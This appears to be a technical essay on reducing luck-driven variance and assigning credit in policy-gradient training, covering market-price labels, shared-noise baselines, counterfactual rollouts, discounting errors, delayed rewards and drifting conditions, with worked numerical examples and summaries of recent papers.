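A trainer can use a market price instead of the outcome as the label. Prediction market contracts pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Levy used the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions and gave the models short news summaries. Cross-entropy, the log-score penalty averaged over the probabilities that the price implies, fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general model, scored 0.62.

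These results show that the small models learned to imitate prices, which isn't the same as predicting outcomes better. The results also don't isolate the effect of the label, because Levy's outcome-trained models used different questions and had to find their own information on Wikipedia.

Prices have a large advantage in principle because they remove most of the luck. For an event with a probability of 0.6, the outcome has a variance of 0.24 around that probability. If prices typically miss that probability by 5 percentage points, in random directions, their variance is 0.0025, so one price estimates the probability about as accurately as the average of 96 independent outcomes. This supports Levy's view that learning from probabilities can be faster by orders of magnitude. Prices are also available before the event resolves.

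That calculation fails if the errors are all in the same direction. If prices for one kind of event are always 5 points too high, training on more of them reinforces the error. The average of 96 outcomes also has a typical error of 5 points, but that error shrinks as more events are added. So when prices have a persistent error of that size, they are a better label than outcomes only if there are fewer than about 100 comparable events.

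Forecasters can also use market prices as information. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the current price, all the models' forecasts moved close to it and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the general models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. The researchers hid the price during training so that the model had to use evidence instead of copying the market.

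A model's forecasts can contain information that market prices lack, even if its overall score is worse. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on Turtel and colleagues' test questions, far better than their model's 0.190. In a simulation, the model still earned $52 by buying one contract on each question, at a total cost of $433. If the prices had been right and the outcomes independent, luck would typically have produced a gain or loss of only about $14. But the untrained model and o1 also made money, so some of the quoted prices may have been out of date.

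A trainer can look for persistent errors in market prices by comparing past prices with outcomes, separately for each topic and price range. On the same 1,265 questions, the market's calibration error was 0.043. With about 126 questions per bin, luck alone would produce an error of nearly 0.03, so even with this many outcomes a trainer can't detect biases of only a few points.

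## Removing luck that all the options share

Some events raise or lower the return of every option by about the same amount. A recession hurts most investments, and a flu epidemic slows recovery whichever treatment a clinic chose. A trainer can remove this kind of luck by comparing actions under the same events. In forecasting, this comparison doesn't remove the luck in the outcome, because the outcome that all rollouts share decides which forecast scores better.

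Suppose a policy chooses between two funds, and good years and recessions are equally likely:

| Conditions | Return of fund X | Return of fund Y | Average of the two | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | +20 | +18 | +19 | +2 |
| Recession | −12 | −14 | −13 | +2 |
| Average | +4 | +2 | +3 | +2 |

Fund X always does 2 points better than fund Y in the same year. But if the policy tries X in one year and Y in another, Y does better a quarter of the time, because there was a recession in X's year and not in Y's.

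The ordinary baseline of 3 gives both funds a positive advantage in a good year (+17 and +15) and a negative one in a recession (−15 and −17). If the trainer instead subtracts the average for that kind of year, X always gets +1 and Y always gets −1. When the policy picks each fund half the time, it takes 256 episodes with the ordinary baseline for the noise in the gradient to fall to the size of the signal. With the year's own average, a single episode gives the exact gradient. The lower limit on episodes derived earlier doesn't apply here, because it assumed that outcomes were the only evidence, and here the trainer also records the kind of year.

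### Running a simulator with the same random numbers

In a simulator, the trainer can try both actions from the same situation and reuse the random numbers that determine outside events. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

For treatments A and B, the simulator could draw one random number U between 0 and 1 for each patient. A succeeds if U is below 0.55, and B succeeds if U is below 0.50. The two results then differ for only 5% of patients, always in A's favour. The variance of the difference falls from 0.4975 to 0.0475, so meeting the medical standard takes about 150 pairs of trials instead of 1,560.

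Each random number must determine the same event in both runs. If the third number sets the weather on day three in one run, it must do so in the other, even if one action leads to a longer series of events. Otherwise luck soon differs between the runs, and comparing them is no better than comparing independent runs.

### Baselines that use outside events

A trainer who can't run both actions may still be able to record the outside events and include them in the baseline. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies a policy that sends incoming computing jobs to one of two equally fast servers. The best rule is to pick the shorter queue. But jobs arrive at random and a few are very large, so a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad.

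The baseline is the expected return given the current situation and the full sequence of jobs that arrived afterwards. Only the training procedure uses that sequence, after the episode, so the policy chooses without it. Using this baseline cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward on new job sequences by 33%. Only the policy trained this way came close to the shorter-queue rule.

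Predicting returns from a long sequence of events is hard, and a network that took the whole sequence as input gave no significant improvement over the ordinary baseline. Mao and colleagues instead ran several episodes with the same sequence. They adapted the baseline to the sequence using half the episodes, applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. On three simulated robot tasks with random disturbances, such as walking in gusts of wind, the test reward was between 25% and three times higher than with an ordinary baseline.

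The method therefore suits problems where the trainer can replay the outside events. For example, a trader can replay a recorded year of prices if the trades are too small to move those prices. A clinic can still compare patients treated during the same epidemic, even though it can't replay the epidemic.

### When later information biases the update

A baseline may use later information only if, given the situation, that information carries no trace of the action taken. Let z be the later information and b(z) the baseline. In a given situation, subtracting the baseline changes the average update by

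−Σ P(z) b(z) Σ P(a | z) ∇log π(a)

where the outer sum runs over z and the inner one over actions. If z carries no trace of the action, P(a | z) is just π(a), and the inner sum is zero, as with any ordinary baseline. If z does carry a trace, the inner sum is generally not zero, and the update is biased.

The words "given the situation" matter because a policy that sees a recession warning may move into bonds, so bond purchases and recessions are correlated in the records. This correlation is harmless when the situation includes the warning, because the purchase then gives no further information about the recession.

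Now suppose the clinic puts a blood test taken a week after treatment into the baseline. Treatment A works partly by improving the result of this test:

| Treatment | Good test | Recovery after a good test | Recovery after a bad test | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 65% | 40% | 50% |

If the policy picks each treatment half the time, 61.7% of patients with a good test recover, and 38.8% of those with a bad one. With these rates as baselines, the average baseline is 0.571 for A and 0.479 for B. The average advantage is then −0.021 for A and +0.021 for B, so the policy learns to prefer B, the worse treatment. The baseline subtracts the credit A should get for improving the test, and more episodes don't correct this.

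Mesnard and colleagues prove that a trainer can correct such a baseline by multiplying it by π(a)/P(a | z), the action's probability before the later information z is known divided by its probability once z is known. In the clinic, this brings the average baseline back to 0.525 for both treatments. However, the weights can add variance, and they fail if z rules out an action.

### Learning which later information to use

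Often nobody can list in advance which events the action didn't affect. Mesnard and colleagues train a network to produce a summary of the whole episode that meets two goals. The first is that the summary should predict the return. The second is that another network predicting the action from the summary should do no better than one given only the situation. If the summary meets the second goal exactly, the gradient is unbiased and the average squared advantage estimate is no larger than with the ordinary value baseline. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the resulting advantage as the action's own contribution, separated from luck.

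Mesnard and colleagues tested this on a matching problem in which the policy receives a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. Random noise is added to the reward, and afterwards the learner receives a set of measurements that mix the number, the action and the noise. More noise severely hurt the ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected their method. If the baseline used the raw measurements, it could predict the return exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. They compare this failure to learned helplessness.

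The method did worse than usual when there was almost no noise, because the summary still contained a little information about the action. As a result, the method counted part of the policy's own effect as luck. When the noise was large, the benefit of removing luck outweighed this error.

They also used a game in which picking up a key early on lets the player open a door at the end for a small reward. In between, the player collects apples, which are worth either 1 or 10 each for the whole episode. An agent trained in the ordinary way with a learned critic needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The agent reached that rate much sooner with the hindsight baseline, which could account for how much the apples were worth in each episode.

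### REINFORCE Look Back

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hindsight baseline with imagined episodes. Its method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), uses them to estimate what return other actions would have had under the chance events that actually occurred.

They describe the world with a structural causal model, which separates fixed rules from chance:

next situation = f(situation, action, u)

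Here f is a fixed function and u is the noise, meaning everything random in the world at that step. The policy's own random choices have separate noise. After observing a step, the learner infers which values of u could have produced it and applies f again with a different action. The observation may determine u completely, as when it shows which obstacle appeared. If it doesn't, as with a gamble nobody played, the learner draws u from the values that fit the observation.

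One update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the episode.
2. At a decision, draw G − 1 fresh actions from the policy.
3. For each one, work out what would have followed under the recorded noise, with the policy making its later choices afresh.
4. Treat the real episode and the imagined ones as a group of G, and update the policy with the RLOO formula.

For a single decision, the estimate is

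(1/G) Σ (R_j − b_j) ∇log π(a_j)

where b_j is the average of the other G − 1 returns. Ordinary RLOO differs only in giving each rollout its own luck. In a recession, a real return of −12 from fund X meets an imagined −14 from fund Y, and the recession drops out. In longer episodes, the trainer can repeat the procedure at every step or branch only at the start, which is cheaper and also unbiased.

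Kim and colleagues prove that RLB is unbiased if the counterfactuals are exact, the real episode comes from the current policy, and each imagined episode draws its own actions. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent across steps, that it is independent of the policy's random choices, and that its distribution doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. A hidden cause that persists, such as a patient's unrecorded allergy, makes the noise at different steps dependent, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

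Lower variance takes more. Let V(u) be the average return over the policy's actions under noise u. Its standard deviation, σ_luck, measures luck that strikes whatever the policy does. What remains of the return after subtracting V(u) is the effect of the actions. Let σ_inter be the largest amount, again as a standard deviation, by which the noise changes that effect for any fixed choice of actions. RLB is guaranteed to have no more variance than RLOO if

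σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(G + 4)) × σ_inter

For groups of four, shared luck has to be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. For the two funds, σ_luck is 16 and σ_inter is zero, so the condition holds easily.

### What RLB achieved in experiments

Kim and colleagues used a version of the matching problem in which noise with standard deviation σ shifts the chosen number before it is scored. The best average reward is 0, and random choice earns about −73. They gave each method ten million interactions and used groups of four:

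| σ | Gradient variance, RLOO | Gradient variance, RLB | Final reward, RLOO | Final reward, RLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18,794 | 1,551 | −38.9 | −15.0 |
| 60 | 268,276 | 5,989 | −56.9 | −25.5 |

At σ = 0.1 the two variances were equal, as there was almost no luck to remove.

These figures use exact counterfactuals. Kim and colleagues also trained a small model to predict them from pairs of simulated outcomes that shared the same noise. At σ = 60, the gradient estimate based on these predictions had practically the same variance as with exact counterfactuals, and its bias was 0.3% of the size of the true gradient. When an ordinary model of the environment generated RLOO's extra rollouts, the bias was 1.8 times the size of the true gradient. In their reproduction of Mesnard and colleagues' method, it was 8.7 times, which shows how much bias an imperfectly cleaned summary can add.

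Larger groups help RLB less than they help RLOO. At σ = 60 and a fixed budget of 256 trajectories, RLB's variance was lowest with groups of four to eight and almost three times higher with groups of 64. Every member of a group shares one draw of the noise, so larger groups leave fewer draws to average over.

Paired outcomes exist only where a simulator can repeat its noise. For other cases, Kim and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture. They trained it on recordings of Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps, ducks or stands still as obstacles appear at random. Running the model backwards from the observed next frame recovers the noise behind it, and running it forwards from that noise with a different action gives the counterfactual frame.

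With simulated counterfactuals, RLB hit 3.3% of obstacles on average over 15 training runs, and RLOO hit 7.3%. With the diffusion model, RLB hit 3.8%. RLOO's standard deviation between runs was 14 points, so a few failed runs could easily account for much of its average. RLB's clearer gain is in consistency, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. PPO also hit 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and used no counterfactuals. Training with the diffusion model took about 75 minutes per 100 updates instead of 7.

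The dinosaur experiment tested whether the recovered noise leaked information about which action the player had really taken. A classifier could identify that action from the noise 98% of the time, against 33% by chance. But it did no better with the finished counterfactual frame (53.4%) than with only the previous frame and the new action (54.8%), so the leak apparently disappeared before it could affect the imagined returns. The measured bias was also small.

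In a simpler version of the key-and-door game, RLB succeeded 95.8% of the time with simulated counterfactuals and 98.2% with a learned model. PPO reached 98.1%, and a baseline like the one Mao and colleagues propose reached 40%. On a task that mixed several delayed choices, RLB succeeded at least 99.7% of the time and RLOO 82%. So RLB consistently improves on RLOO when shared luck is large, but an ordinary critic can sometimes do as well.

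### When sharing luck makes learning slower

RLB does worse when chance decides which action is better. Kim and colleagues constructed a problem with two actions, a = 1 and a = −1, and the return

R = λw + a(u + μ)

Both w and u are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The term λw is luck that both actions share, and λ sets its size. The term u favours one action or the other at random, while the small constant μ makes a = 1 better on average. With groups of four, at a policy that picks each action half the time, the variances compare as follows:

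| Shared luck λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of RLB divided by that of RLOO | 3.45 | 2.77 | 1.75 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Without shared luck, RLB has 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. All four members of an RLB group share the same u, so if u favours the worse action, the whole group pushes the policy the wrong way. RLOO draws u four times, and the draws partly cancel. As λ grows, RLOO's variance increases, while RLB's stays the same because λw drops out of every comparison. The two variances are equal at λ = 1.58, which agrees with the paper's formula for this problem, √(G − 2 + 2/G). This is well below the general condition's threshold of 3.8, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary.

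The effect on training was smaller. After 2,000 updates without shared luck, the average probability of the better action was 83.5% with RLB and 85.5% with RLOO. At λ = 3, RLB still reached 83.5%, but RLOO fell to 79.0%.

Forecasting resembles the case without shared luck. Before using the same chance events for every option, a trainer should therefore check whether those events mostly raise or lower all the returns together or change their order. A few hundred paired runs in a simulator would show this.

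### What the data cannot settle

Records of real decisions show only one result per case, so they can't show how the results of different actions in the same case are related. In the simulator above, A succeeds when U is below 0.55 and B when U is below 0.50. In another simulator, B could succeed when U is above 0.50 instead. In both, A succeeds 55% of the time and B 50%, so no one could tell the simulators apart using such records, however many there were.

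But they differ on individual patients. If a patient recovered on B, the first simulator implies that A would certainly have worked too, while the second implies that A would have worked only 10% of the time. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that, in general, even a perfect model of what follows each action doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action.

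This ambiguity doesn't change RLB's average update. Multiplying out the estimator gives two kinds of term. Some multiply an episode's return by the gradient for its own action, and their average depends only on how often each result follows each action, which is the same in every valid model. The others multiply one episode's return by the gradient for another episode's action. These average zero under any valid model because the imagined episodes draw their actions independently. Kim and colleagues conclude that any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives an unbiased estimate.

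The variance, however, depends on the simulator. Telling A from B takes about 150 pairs in the first simulator and about 2,975 in the second, nearly twice as many as with independent trials. In the second simulator, luck that helps A hurts B, so sharing it adds noise to the comparison.

Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of causal model matters in RiverSwim, a small standard problem in which an agent swims against a current towards a large reward. The models they compared had identical transition probabilities, and all gave nearly the same average gradient and final return. With every model, RLOO's variance was between 0.89 and 1.08 times RLB's at a random policy and about twice RLB's near the best policy. These results are reassuring, but every model they tested used the same rule for turning noise into results for both actions, whereas the second simulator reverses the noise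 for one action.

Physical knowledge can sometimes narrow the choice. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. If the current would push the boat equally on any heading, then

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

An ordinary model makes the prediction, and the observed outcome supplies the effect of the current. This works well over short steps when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. On four simulators, it let the model explain 86–96% of the variance in the true counterfactuals, up from 38–46%. It fails at sudden contacts and when the disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does.

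If a trainer applied the same rule directly to returns and used the results as baselines, the observed return would cancel out of every comparison between actions, leaving only the model's predicted difference between them. Errors in the model would then distort the policy's training, just as a critic's errors do at λ = 0, until the trainer fitted the model to new outcomes.

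## Assigning credit when the result comes late

A software repair or a season of trading involves many decisions before anyone knows the result. If the only reward comes at the end, the policy gradient applies it to every action in the episode. A success makes all of those actions more likely, including the ones that did not contribute to the success.

### Fifty steps, one of which matters

Suppose an episode has 50 steps with two actions each, and the policy picks each action half the time. One step is the choice between A and B from the running example, and the other 49 have no effect on the result. Each step has its own parameter, and the baseline is 0.525.

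Measured in units of the step size, the update moves each of the 50 parameters 0.2375 towards the action taken after a success and 0.2625 away from it after a failure. At the step that matters, these movements average 0.0125 towards A. At the other 49 steps they average zero, but the parameters still drift at random. After n episodes, each of those 49 parameters has typically drifted by about 0.25√n, while the one that matters has moved by about 0.0125n.

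| Episodes | Expected shift at the step that matters | Typical drift at another step | Other steps that drift further than the expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 30 of 49 |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 16 of 49 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 10 | 2 of 49 |
| 3,600 | 45 | 15 | Usually none |

The shifts are in units of the step size, which has to be small enough to keep the policy near even odds. It takes about 40,000 episodes for the average update at an irrelevant step to fall to a tenth of the true signal.

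If every step had its own parameter, this drift would do no harm, because the 49 choices don't affect the result. But in a neural network, the steps share parameters. If all 50 updates fall on one shared parameter, the signal stays the same and the variance is 50 times as large. The noise then falls to the size of the signal after about 20,000 episodes instead of 400.

Pernot and Retault (2026) derive the general rule in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a step routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns. The decision density ρ is the share of steps that are not routine. Under their assumptions, using a perfect critic to credit each step separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. If one step in 50 is not routine, 1/√ρ is about 7, which corresponds to needing 50 times fewer episodes. In an artificial environment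 with an adjustable ρ, this rule explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured improvement.

The difficulty of assigning credit therefore depends on more than the length of an episode. If most steps matter, a single score for the whole episode can do about as well as a critic. The critic's benefit also disappears if its errors are large compared with ρ, and shrinks once the policy chooses its routine actions with probability near 1, because those actions then add little noise.

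### Ways to give credit sooner

The alternatives to waiting for the full return reduce the noise by relying on something other than the final result.

| Method | Credit for the action at step t | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | R − V(s_t) | None | High: includes all later luck |
| Discounting | r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … − V(s_t) | Undervalues late rewards | Lower |
| Bootstrapping | r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | The critic's errors | Low |
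| Return redistribution | g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the return predicted after step t | The predictor's errors | Low |
| Hindsight credit | (1 − π(a_t)/h(a_t)) × R, where h is the action's probability given the return | Errors in h | Low if h is accurate |
| Step or turn rewards | A separate score c_t | Any mismatch between the scores and the final result | Usually low |

### Discounting

Discounting reduces the influence of luck in later rewards, but it also changes the goal. With γ = 0.99, an immediate reward of 1 is worth slightly more than a reward of 2 that comes 69 steps later.

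The usual way of programming it adds another error. The gradient of the expected discounted return is

E[Σ γ^t × Q_γ(s_t, a_t) × ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

where Q_γ is the expected discounted return from step t onwards. Many programs leave out the factor γ^t, so that late steps still count. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not equal the gradient of any function. There may be no objective at all that it climbs.

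The proof uses two choices in a row, with a reward of 1 only if the policy makes both correctly. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second choices are correct, each controlled by its own parameter, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their derivatives. The update is γp₁′p₂ for the first parameter and p₁p₂′ for the second. If these were partial derivatives of one function, differentiating the first update with respect to the second parameter would give the same result as differentiating the second update with respect to the first parameter. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

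In a further example, the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the probability p of action 1 at both of two choices, and γ is 0:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | +1 | −1 |
| Second choice | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

Always choosing action 1 gives a total of 99, and always choosing action 2 gives −99. Action 1 also has the higher discounted return, which at γ = 0 is just the first reward. But without the factor γ^t, the update gives the immediate rewards of both choices equal weight. The average update is then 2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy moves steadily towards action 2. This average is exact, so more episodes would not help.

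A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist for 0.99 in long problems. They reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library and found that all eight leave out the factor, while only one of the papers mentions the omission. They acknowledge that such methods work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient, with an error that disappears when γ is set to 1.

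### Bootstrapping and redistributing the return

Bootstrapping replaces later rewards with a critic's prediction, as generalized advantage estimation does in part. With one-step updates, the effect of a delayed reward on the critic's values moves back only one step per episode. In a fixed chain with a learning rate of 0.1, the value 50 steps before the end needs about 500 episodes to get halfway to the right level. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the critic's bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

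The critic's input may also not show what an early action changed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a task in which the first choice decides the final reward, but the states in between look the same after either choice. A policy trained with a critic's predictions from those states did not learn which first choice was better. A policy trained with full returns did, but it learned less well when the researchers added random rewards along the way.

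RUDDER rewards each action with the change it causes in the expected return. A network predicts the episode's final return after every step, and the redistributed reward is the difference between consecutive predictions. In the 50-step example, a perfect predictor's estimate would rise from 0.525 to 0.55 when the policy chose A, so A would get +0.025 immediately and the 49 irrelevant actions would get zero. A correction after the last step, equal to the return minus the final prediction, keeps the episode's total reward unchanged, so redistribution doesn't change which policy is best.

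That correction contains the luck, so if the trainer credits each action with all later redistributed rewards, the credit includes the luck again. Crediting an action with only its own redistributed reward leaves the predictor's errors uncorrected, as a critic's are at λ = 0. If the last situation reveals the result, the network can also predict the return from that situation without identifying the earlier action that caused it. To discourage this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive situations.

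On three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives. It ended with a higher score than PPO on 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower score on the other 23. The gains were larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because the rewards were delayed. They warn that the method can create spurious rewards and that its network has trouble with very long sequences.

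### Hindsight credit

Harutyunyan and colleagues assign credit by comparing each earlier action's probability given the result (h) with its probability under the policy (π). In the 50-step example, an irrelevant action is equally likely whether or not the episode succeeded, so h equals π and the action gets zero credit.

At the step that matters, a fraction 0.55/1.05 of successes follow A, so h is 0.524 for A and 0.476 for B. A success after A receives a credit of +0.045, a success after B receives −0.05, and failures receive none because their return is 0. On average, A gets 0.55 × 0.045 = +0.025 and B gets 0.50 × (−0.05) = −0.025, which are the true advantages. With the exact h, the noise in the credit from a single episode is only about as large as the signal.

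But a model has to estimate h, and telling 0.524 from 0.5 with an error no larger than the gap takes about 440 successes, or 840 episodes. For a single choice, hindsight therefore shifts the estimation to another model without reducing the number of episodes needed. It can save episodes if that model generalizes, for example by learning from many situations that a certain kind of action never affects the result.

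Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a version that conditions on later states instead of the return. It performed best in their delayed-choice test with random rewards, where the return-based version did about as well as ordinary training. When the later states were hidden, the state-based version failed, but the return-based version still helped.

Language models have so many possible actions that h is harder to estimate. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), that method estimates h by running the language model again with the outcome included in its input. This avoids training another model, but the accuracy of the credit then depends on how well the language model identifies what caused the result.

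### Rewards for single turns

A trainer can also score each turn separately, for instance by how much visible progress it made. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), using customer-service tasks where a program checks the final state of a shop's database. In each run, they trained Qwen3-14B for one update on the same batch of rollouts, changing only the reward and how they spread it over the turns. They then measured how fully the trained agent met the database conditions on new tasks.

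| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, applied to every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, applied to every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, concentrated on the turns that made it | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

In all five runs, concentrating credit on the turns that made progress did worse than spreading it evenly. In 98% of rollouts, all the visible progress came from one turn, the final change to the database. Success needed a chain of five to eight tool calls, but most of them were lookups, which earned no credit because they didn't change the database. The comparison with random turns is less certain because it had only four runs, and neither comparison shows what happens after many updates.

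This fits with Pernot and Retault's work, because a necessary lookup is not routine if the policy might skip it. Giving each turn separate credit helps when that credit estimates the turn's effect on the final result, and visible progress can be a poor estimate of that effect.

*TRACE* (2026) instead rewards each turn with the change in an estimated value. These changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless turns. The method also keeps the outcome reward, so the final result still influences training when the estimates are wrong.

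### A simulated business with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a simulation in which a model buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the model carries over only its own notes. It can search the business's records, place orders and decide whether to cover shortages with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The grade is the change in the value of the business over the 90 days.

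Six businesses each come in three versions that look identical on the first day. The first version is stable. In the second, customers who receive too little gradually order less. In the third, customers do the same, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

In 859 runs of 16 models, only three models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. GPT-6 Astra did best, with $7,749. A scripted expert made $10,795.

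The researchers also examined 323 runs by nine models in which customers reacted to shortages. The model wrote down that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders in 21.4% of these runs, but it both wrote this down and protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7%. The 3.7% figure excludes models that had protected their customers from the start, so it measures late corrections rather than overall management. Still, when the researchers replayed 50 cases in which a model had noted that it should restock, they found that placing the noted orders would have raised value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

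Bansal and colleagues first tried to train better buying with an early signal, rewarding a model each morning for how well it restocked onions compared with the fixed rule. The daily scores rose, but 90-day profit fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. They report no dollar figure for the fall, but they explain that the daily score included the benefit of more onions and did not account for the costs that arise because products share delivery fees, stock ages over several days, and all purchases draw on the same cash.

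They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the final profit. To shorten the wait for that result, they restored the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run and had the model finish the 90 days four times. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it beat the earlier run's profit and 0 otherwise. All continuations faced the same random events, so comparing them removed much of the effect of shared luck.

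Rewarding profit in dollars worked less well. A run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which gave the other three continuations large positive advantages even when they were mediocre. On the same starting states, 69% of runs finished, compared with 94% under the simpler reward.

On a business neither model had seen, the trained model lost $4,495 on average and the untrained model lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour is clearer: the trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model. Training consisted of only four updates and covered only mornings late in the run, so it could not directly reward good decisions in the first two months.

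### Restarting from intermediate steps

Software tasks allow a more direct measurement, because a computer can restore a project to the state it was in at any step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained an agent to repair programs in up to 50 actions, with a final reward of 1 if the repair passed hidden tests. From each rollout, their method selects up to four steps, favouring those where the policy was uncertain or changed a file. It restores the state before each one, takes a different action and lets the policy finish the task. The advantage of the original action is then

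final reward of the original run − final reward of the replayed run

All other steps keep the ordinary group comparison.

A single replay is noisy because the policy makes new random choices after the alternative action. With A and B, comparing each result with one replay cuts the episodes needed from 400 to about 200, but each episode now has two endings, so the comparison still takes about 400 results. Replay is more useful when rollouts have reached different situations by the step being judged. *RTPO* (2026) explains that a group average then mixes the action's effect with the effects of earlier steps, whereas a replay starts from the same situation as the original.

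The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Comparison | GRPO | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of training rollouts, not counting replays | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Computing time for that comparison, in GPU-hours | 188 | 321 |
| Same training time | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The equal-time comparison is fairer, and the 5-point gain is large compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations below 1 point. Another test used the replayed runs to replace failed rollouts with successful ones. This reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for replay and 33.3% for GRPO at the same smaller budget. Comparing the runs therefore helped more than picking the better one.

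The benefit depends on low restoration overhead. In a small test with one run per setting, replay led GRPO by 2.8 points at the normal overhead and 1.4 points at twice that, and fell slightly behind at four times. Replay also needs tasks that behave the same way each time, so the researchers removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. The average comparison is unbiased for a step fixed in advance, but choosing steps after seeing the whole rollout gives some decisions more weight than others.

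### Deciding whether to wait

1. If enough final results will arrive before the policy has to be ready, wait and use the full return without discounting.
2. If there are too few, look for an earlier signal and test it on completed episodes. For each action, compare the average final result with what the signal predicted. A signal that predicts results well overall can still favour the wrong action.
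3. Compare the signal's bias with the noise of waiting. If it misstates the gap between A and B by 2 percentage points, it is still more accurate than a direct comparison with fewer than about 1,240 final results per option. This assumes that early signals are plentiful. If the bias could be as large as the gap itself, wait.
4. Turn the signal into a prediction of the final result, and reward the change in that prediction. Don't add a separate bonus for activity or visible progress. Keep the final result in the training, and refit the prediction as the policy changes.
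5. If the task can restart from intermediate steps, replay a few uncertain ones. Charge the full cost of the replays and compare the result with ordinary training for the same time.
6. Test whether the credit finds the right steps by giving the same amounts to random steps. If that works equally well, spread the credit evenly.
7. Run some episodes to the end throughout training. If the early signal improves while the final result stays flat or falls, stop using the signal.

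## Learning while conditions change

Waiting for more results also gives conditions more time to change. A policy gradient is unbiased for the conditions that produced the outcomes. If treatment A succeeded 55% of the time last year and succeeds 45% of the time now, an update from last year's episodes is correct on average only for last year's conditions. Importance weights can't correct this because they require the world's old and new outcome probabilities, which nobody knows.

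Training on fresh episodes removes the bias, but a policy that almost always chooses the same action still adapts slowly. If A and B swap success rates after the policy has learned to choose A 99% of the time, it takes about 21,600 episodes to return to choosing A and B equally often, as in the earlier example of recovery from bad luck.

### Choosing how far back to look

A trainer who suspects drift can use only the last n episodes. Suppose a success rate changes steadily by 0.0001 per episode, which is 5 percentage points a year for a clinic that treats 500 patients a year. The episodes in the window are n/2 episodes old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by 0.0001 × n/2. Chance adds a variance of about 0.25/n. Together:

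expected squared error = 0.25/n + (0.0001 × n/2)²

| Window (n) | Error from chance | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 370 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 3,120 | 0.009 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives n³ = 0.5/0.0001², so the best window is about 370 episodes. The last row uses the number of episodes needed to compare A and B reliably under fixed conditions. The smallest achievable error grows with the cube root of the drift, so the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error.

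An error of 0.032 in a single success rate is nearly two-thirds of the 0.05 gap between A and B. The estimated difference between two rates is noisier because each option gets only half of the episodes. If only A's rate drifts, the best window is about 585 episodes and the error in the difference is 0.051, about as large as the gap. If the two rates drift in opposite directions, the error is 0.064.

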